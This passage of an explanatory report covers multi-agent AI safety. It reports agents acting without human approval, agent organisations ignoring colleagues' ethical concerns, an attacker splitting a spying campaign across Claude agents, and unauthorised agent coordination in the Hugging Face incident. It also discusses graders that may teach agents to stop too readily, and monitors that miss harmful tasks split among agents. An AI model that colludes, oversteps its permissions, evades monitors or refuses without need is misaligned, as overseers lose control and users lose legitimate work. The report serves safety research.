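$$(0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$$

Agent 1's expected value for this is 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting is then only 0.32/2 = 0.16, so the agent acts.

If the two profits add up, agent 1's campaign adds $u_1$ whatever agent 2 does, and agents that wait alone also wait together. A small interaction between the profits can change this. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action would wait, but if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, it expects to add 0.55 and no longer waits.

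The proof has fairly restrictive assumptions. There is one overseer, and the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate and know each other's fixed beliefs. The failure also depends on the overseer making mistakes, since a perfect overseer would always pick the best available outcome and the agents would lose nothing by waiting. In the advertising example the agents also have to disagree, because agents with the same beliefs couldn't each think their own campaign was better. Copies of one model might avoid this failure unless their roles lead each to favour its own part of the work.

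An earlier version of the paper has a simpler illustration, outside the formal model, in which expectations about the other agent are enough to make an agent act without human approval. Two countries' cyber-defence agents get 6 each if both wait for approval and 3 each if both act without it. An agent that waits while the other acts gets only 2, so each will act if it expects the other to. Agrawal and colleagues find that both waiting and both acting are stable.

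### AI organisations compared with lone agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the same model behaved differently as a lone agent than as an organisation of agents with different roles. They tested both on 12 tasks where business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consultancy jobs based on US enforcement actions. One of these asked for ways to raise a regional bank's profits, a goal linked to a $355 million settlement over discriminatory lending. In the remaining two tasks, software teams built a news recommender, where false stories attracted more views, and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

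A language model graded the consultancy proposals for business value and for agreement with the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better than lone agents on business value but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Lone agents refused more often, and refusals got perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points excluding refusals. Human raters, who judged 74 proposals without knowing their source, gave organisations 0.38 and lone agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The automatic grader gave them 0.42 and 0.85, so it may exaggerate the gap somewhat.

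The transcripts suggest two causes. First, after a manager split the job, agents given narrow tasks, such as financial projections, tended to overlook ethical limits that their instructions didn't mention. Second, agents failed to correct each other. In the consultancies, agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then left them out of later emails. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

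An attacker can split a job this way on purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which it then gave to other Claude agents.

The gap depended on the model. The table shows how much lower the organisations scored on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
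|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Improvements in a model can therefore carry over to groups, but not reliably. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, though one of them, GPT-4.1, scored low on ethics even alone. The gap didn't depend strongly on how the organisation was arranged in the 90 variants tested, which had 3 to 16 agents, and simple review steps didn't close it. Since each comparison used one finished model, the study shows how organising agents can affect their behaviour but doesn't compare training methods.

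### Teaching agents when to refuse

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was building some training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that teach them to keep to their original task and permissions even when they find exposed passwords or meet persuasive peers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company will expand multi-agent training and evaluations to make agents "adversarially robust over non-verified channels". Neither document gives results for this training, and the outside investigation by METR (2026) didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

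Such training could help with cases like the "GO" message if agents can tell which instructions are authorised. It may help less with answers that agents share unprompted. Agents might also learn to distrust only the channels they practised with. The closest precedent is the business and adversarial training that contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7. OpenAI would need to reward honest refusal without rewarding agents for outwitting whoever sent the bad instruction.

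A reward for staying within the assigned task deals more directly with agents that drift into a group's project. But the developer would have to define every sub-task to include the user's wider aims and limits, because in the organisations that Shen and colleagues studied, the agents that overlooked ethical limits were the ones that concentrated on narrow parts of the job.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This could teach agents to give up too easily. Suppose a solution earns 1, stopping earns 0.3 and failing earns 0. An agent does best by stopping whenever it thinks its chance of success is below 30 per cent, even if the task is hard but not broken. Rewarding stops only on broken tasks would mostly fix this, but developers don't always know which tasks are broken. For example, some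 of the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved may be very difficult rather than broken.

Training with varied partners is another possible remedy. It helped agents work with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked and Hanabi, but those experiments measured only the joint score, and every partner wanted the same result. If every training partner deserves help, more variety could teach an agent to cooperate with a wider range of strangers, including ones it should refuse. For safety, training partners should also differ in honesty and authority, and some tasks should require the agent to work alone.

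### Taking evidence from peers without taking orders

Making agents more suspicious of everyone would help protect them from liars but could make them ignore a colleague with decisive evidence, as in Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks. Suppose half of an agent's peers are honest and answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the other half lie and are right 10 per cent of the time. A random peer's answer is then right half the time, no better than a guess, but an agent that can recognise the honest peers can rely on answers that are right 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic points out that people have reputations, courts and peer review to help with this, and that agents don't yet have equivalents.

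Accepting correction presents a similar problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. It describes designing an agent that is corrigible but not submissive as an unsolved problem. Authority can also be unclear, because an agent's developer, the company that runs it and its user may want different things.

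A peer without authority can still have useful evidence. If a teammate writes "Stop, that server belongs to a hospital", an agent should check who owns the server, but it shouldn't obey just because a teammate said so. Training that penalises any response to unauthorised messages would discourage this check. In the Hugging Face incident, a veto stopped an agent from emailing a dataset's owner, and such training could have prevented that veto. It would also make agents even less likely to listen to a colleague's ethical concerns.

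Developers could partly resolve this by making it easier for a peer to persuade an agent to pause than to take a risk. An unnecessary pause usually only delays the work, while a mistaken "GO" can do lasting damage. But a hostile peer could abuse this rule to stop all work, so agents would still need a way to ask a person to decide.

### What developers test in groups

Developers still mostly test their models one at a time. In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that the only multi-agent evaluations in system cards were some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena. The later card for Opus 5.5 covers groups of up to 100 agents, but the results discussed earlier concern how much those groups achieved. Anthropic's experiments on sabotage and trust come closer to safety tests, but it published them as research, not as requirements for releasing a model.

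Monitoring fills part of the gap. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its planned rules for escalating incidents also list unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. But the foundation cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that read each agent's record separately can miss a harmful task split among several agents.

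The foundation also recommends monitors from a different model family, because copies may fail in the same way. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions will together miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they always miss the same actions.

Several properties of groups of agents still need testing, including how quickly a bad idea spreads and whether a group stops when a person tells it to. According to the foundation, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of bad ideas was easy to limit, which suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. A developer could put one misaligned agent into a group of ordinary ones and then, halfway through a job, order the group to stop. The developer could measure how many agents had followed the misaligned one, how many obeyed the order and whether any reported the problem.

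### Whether explicit training is safer

Training agents together lets developers choose what the agents learn about each other. Developers can include peers that lie, impersonate others or lack authority, reward agents for refusing them, and test the result. A model trained alone may first meet such peers in real use. Avoiding multi-agent training also doesn't prevent collusion, as the pricing experiments showed.

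But explicit training also strengthens skills useful for collusion, such as dividing work, keeping agreements and understanding brief messages. Developers can specify when agents should use these skills, but they can't be sure that agents will learn the limits along with the skills. OpenAI believes something like this led to the unauthorised communication in the Hugging Face incident. Better teamwork also makes each failure more serious. If training halves the number of groups that collude but makes each one three times as harmful, the expected harm rises by half.

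The disagreement is mostly about whether limits on cooperation generalise as well as cooperative skills do, and there is little evidence on this. For agents that will work together, joint training seems the better choice if it includes peers they should refuse and times when they should work alone. If agents train with a team reward and only trustworthy partners, they would get better at cooperating without practising refusal, which may be worse than no joint training. Developers have less reason to take that risk with agents meant to work alone, but they should still test what those agents do when they find each other.
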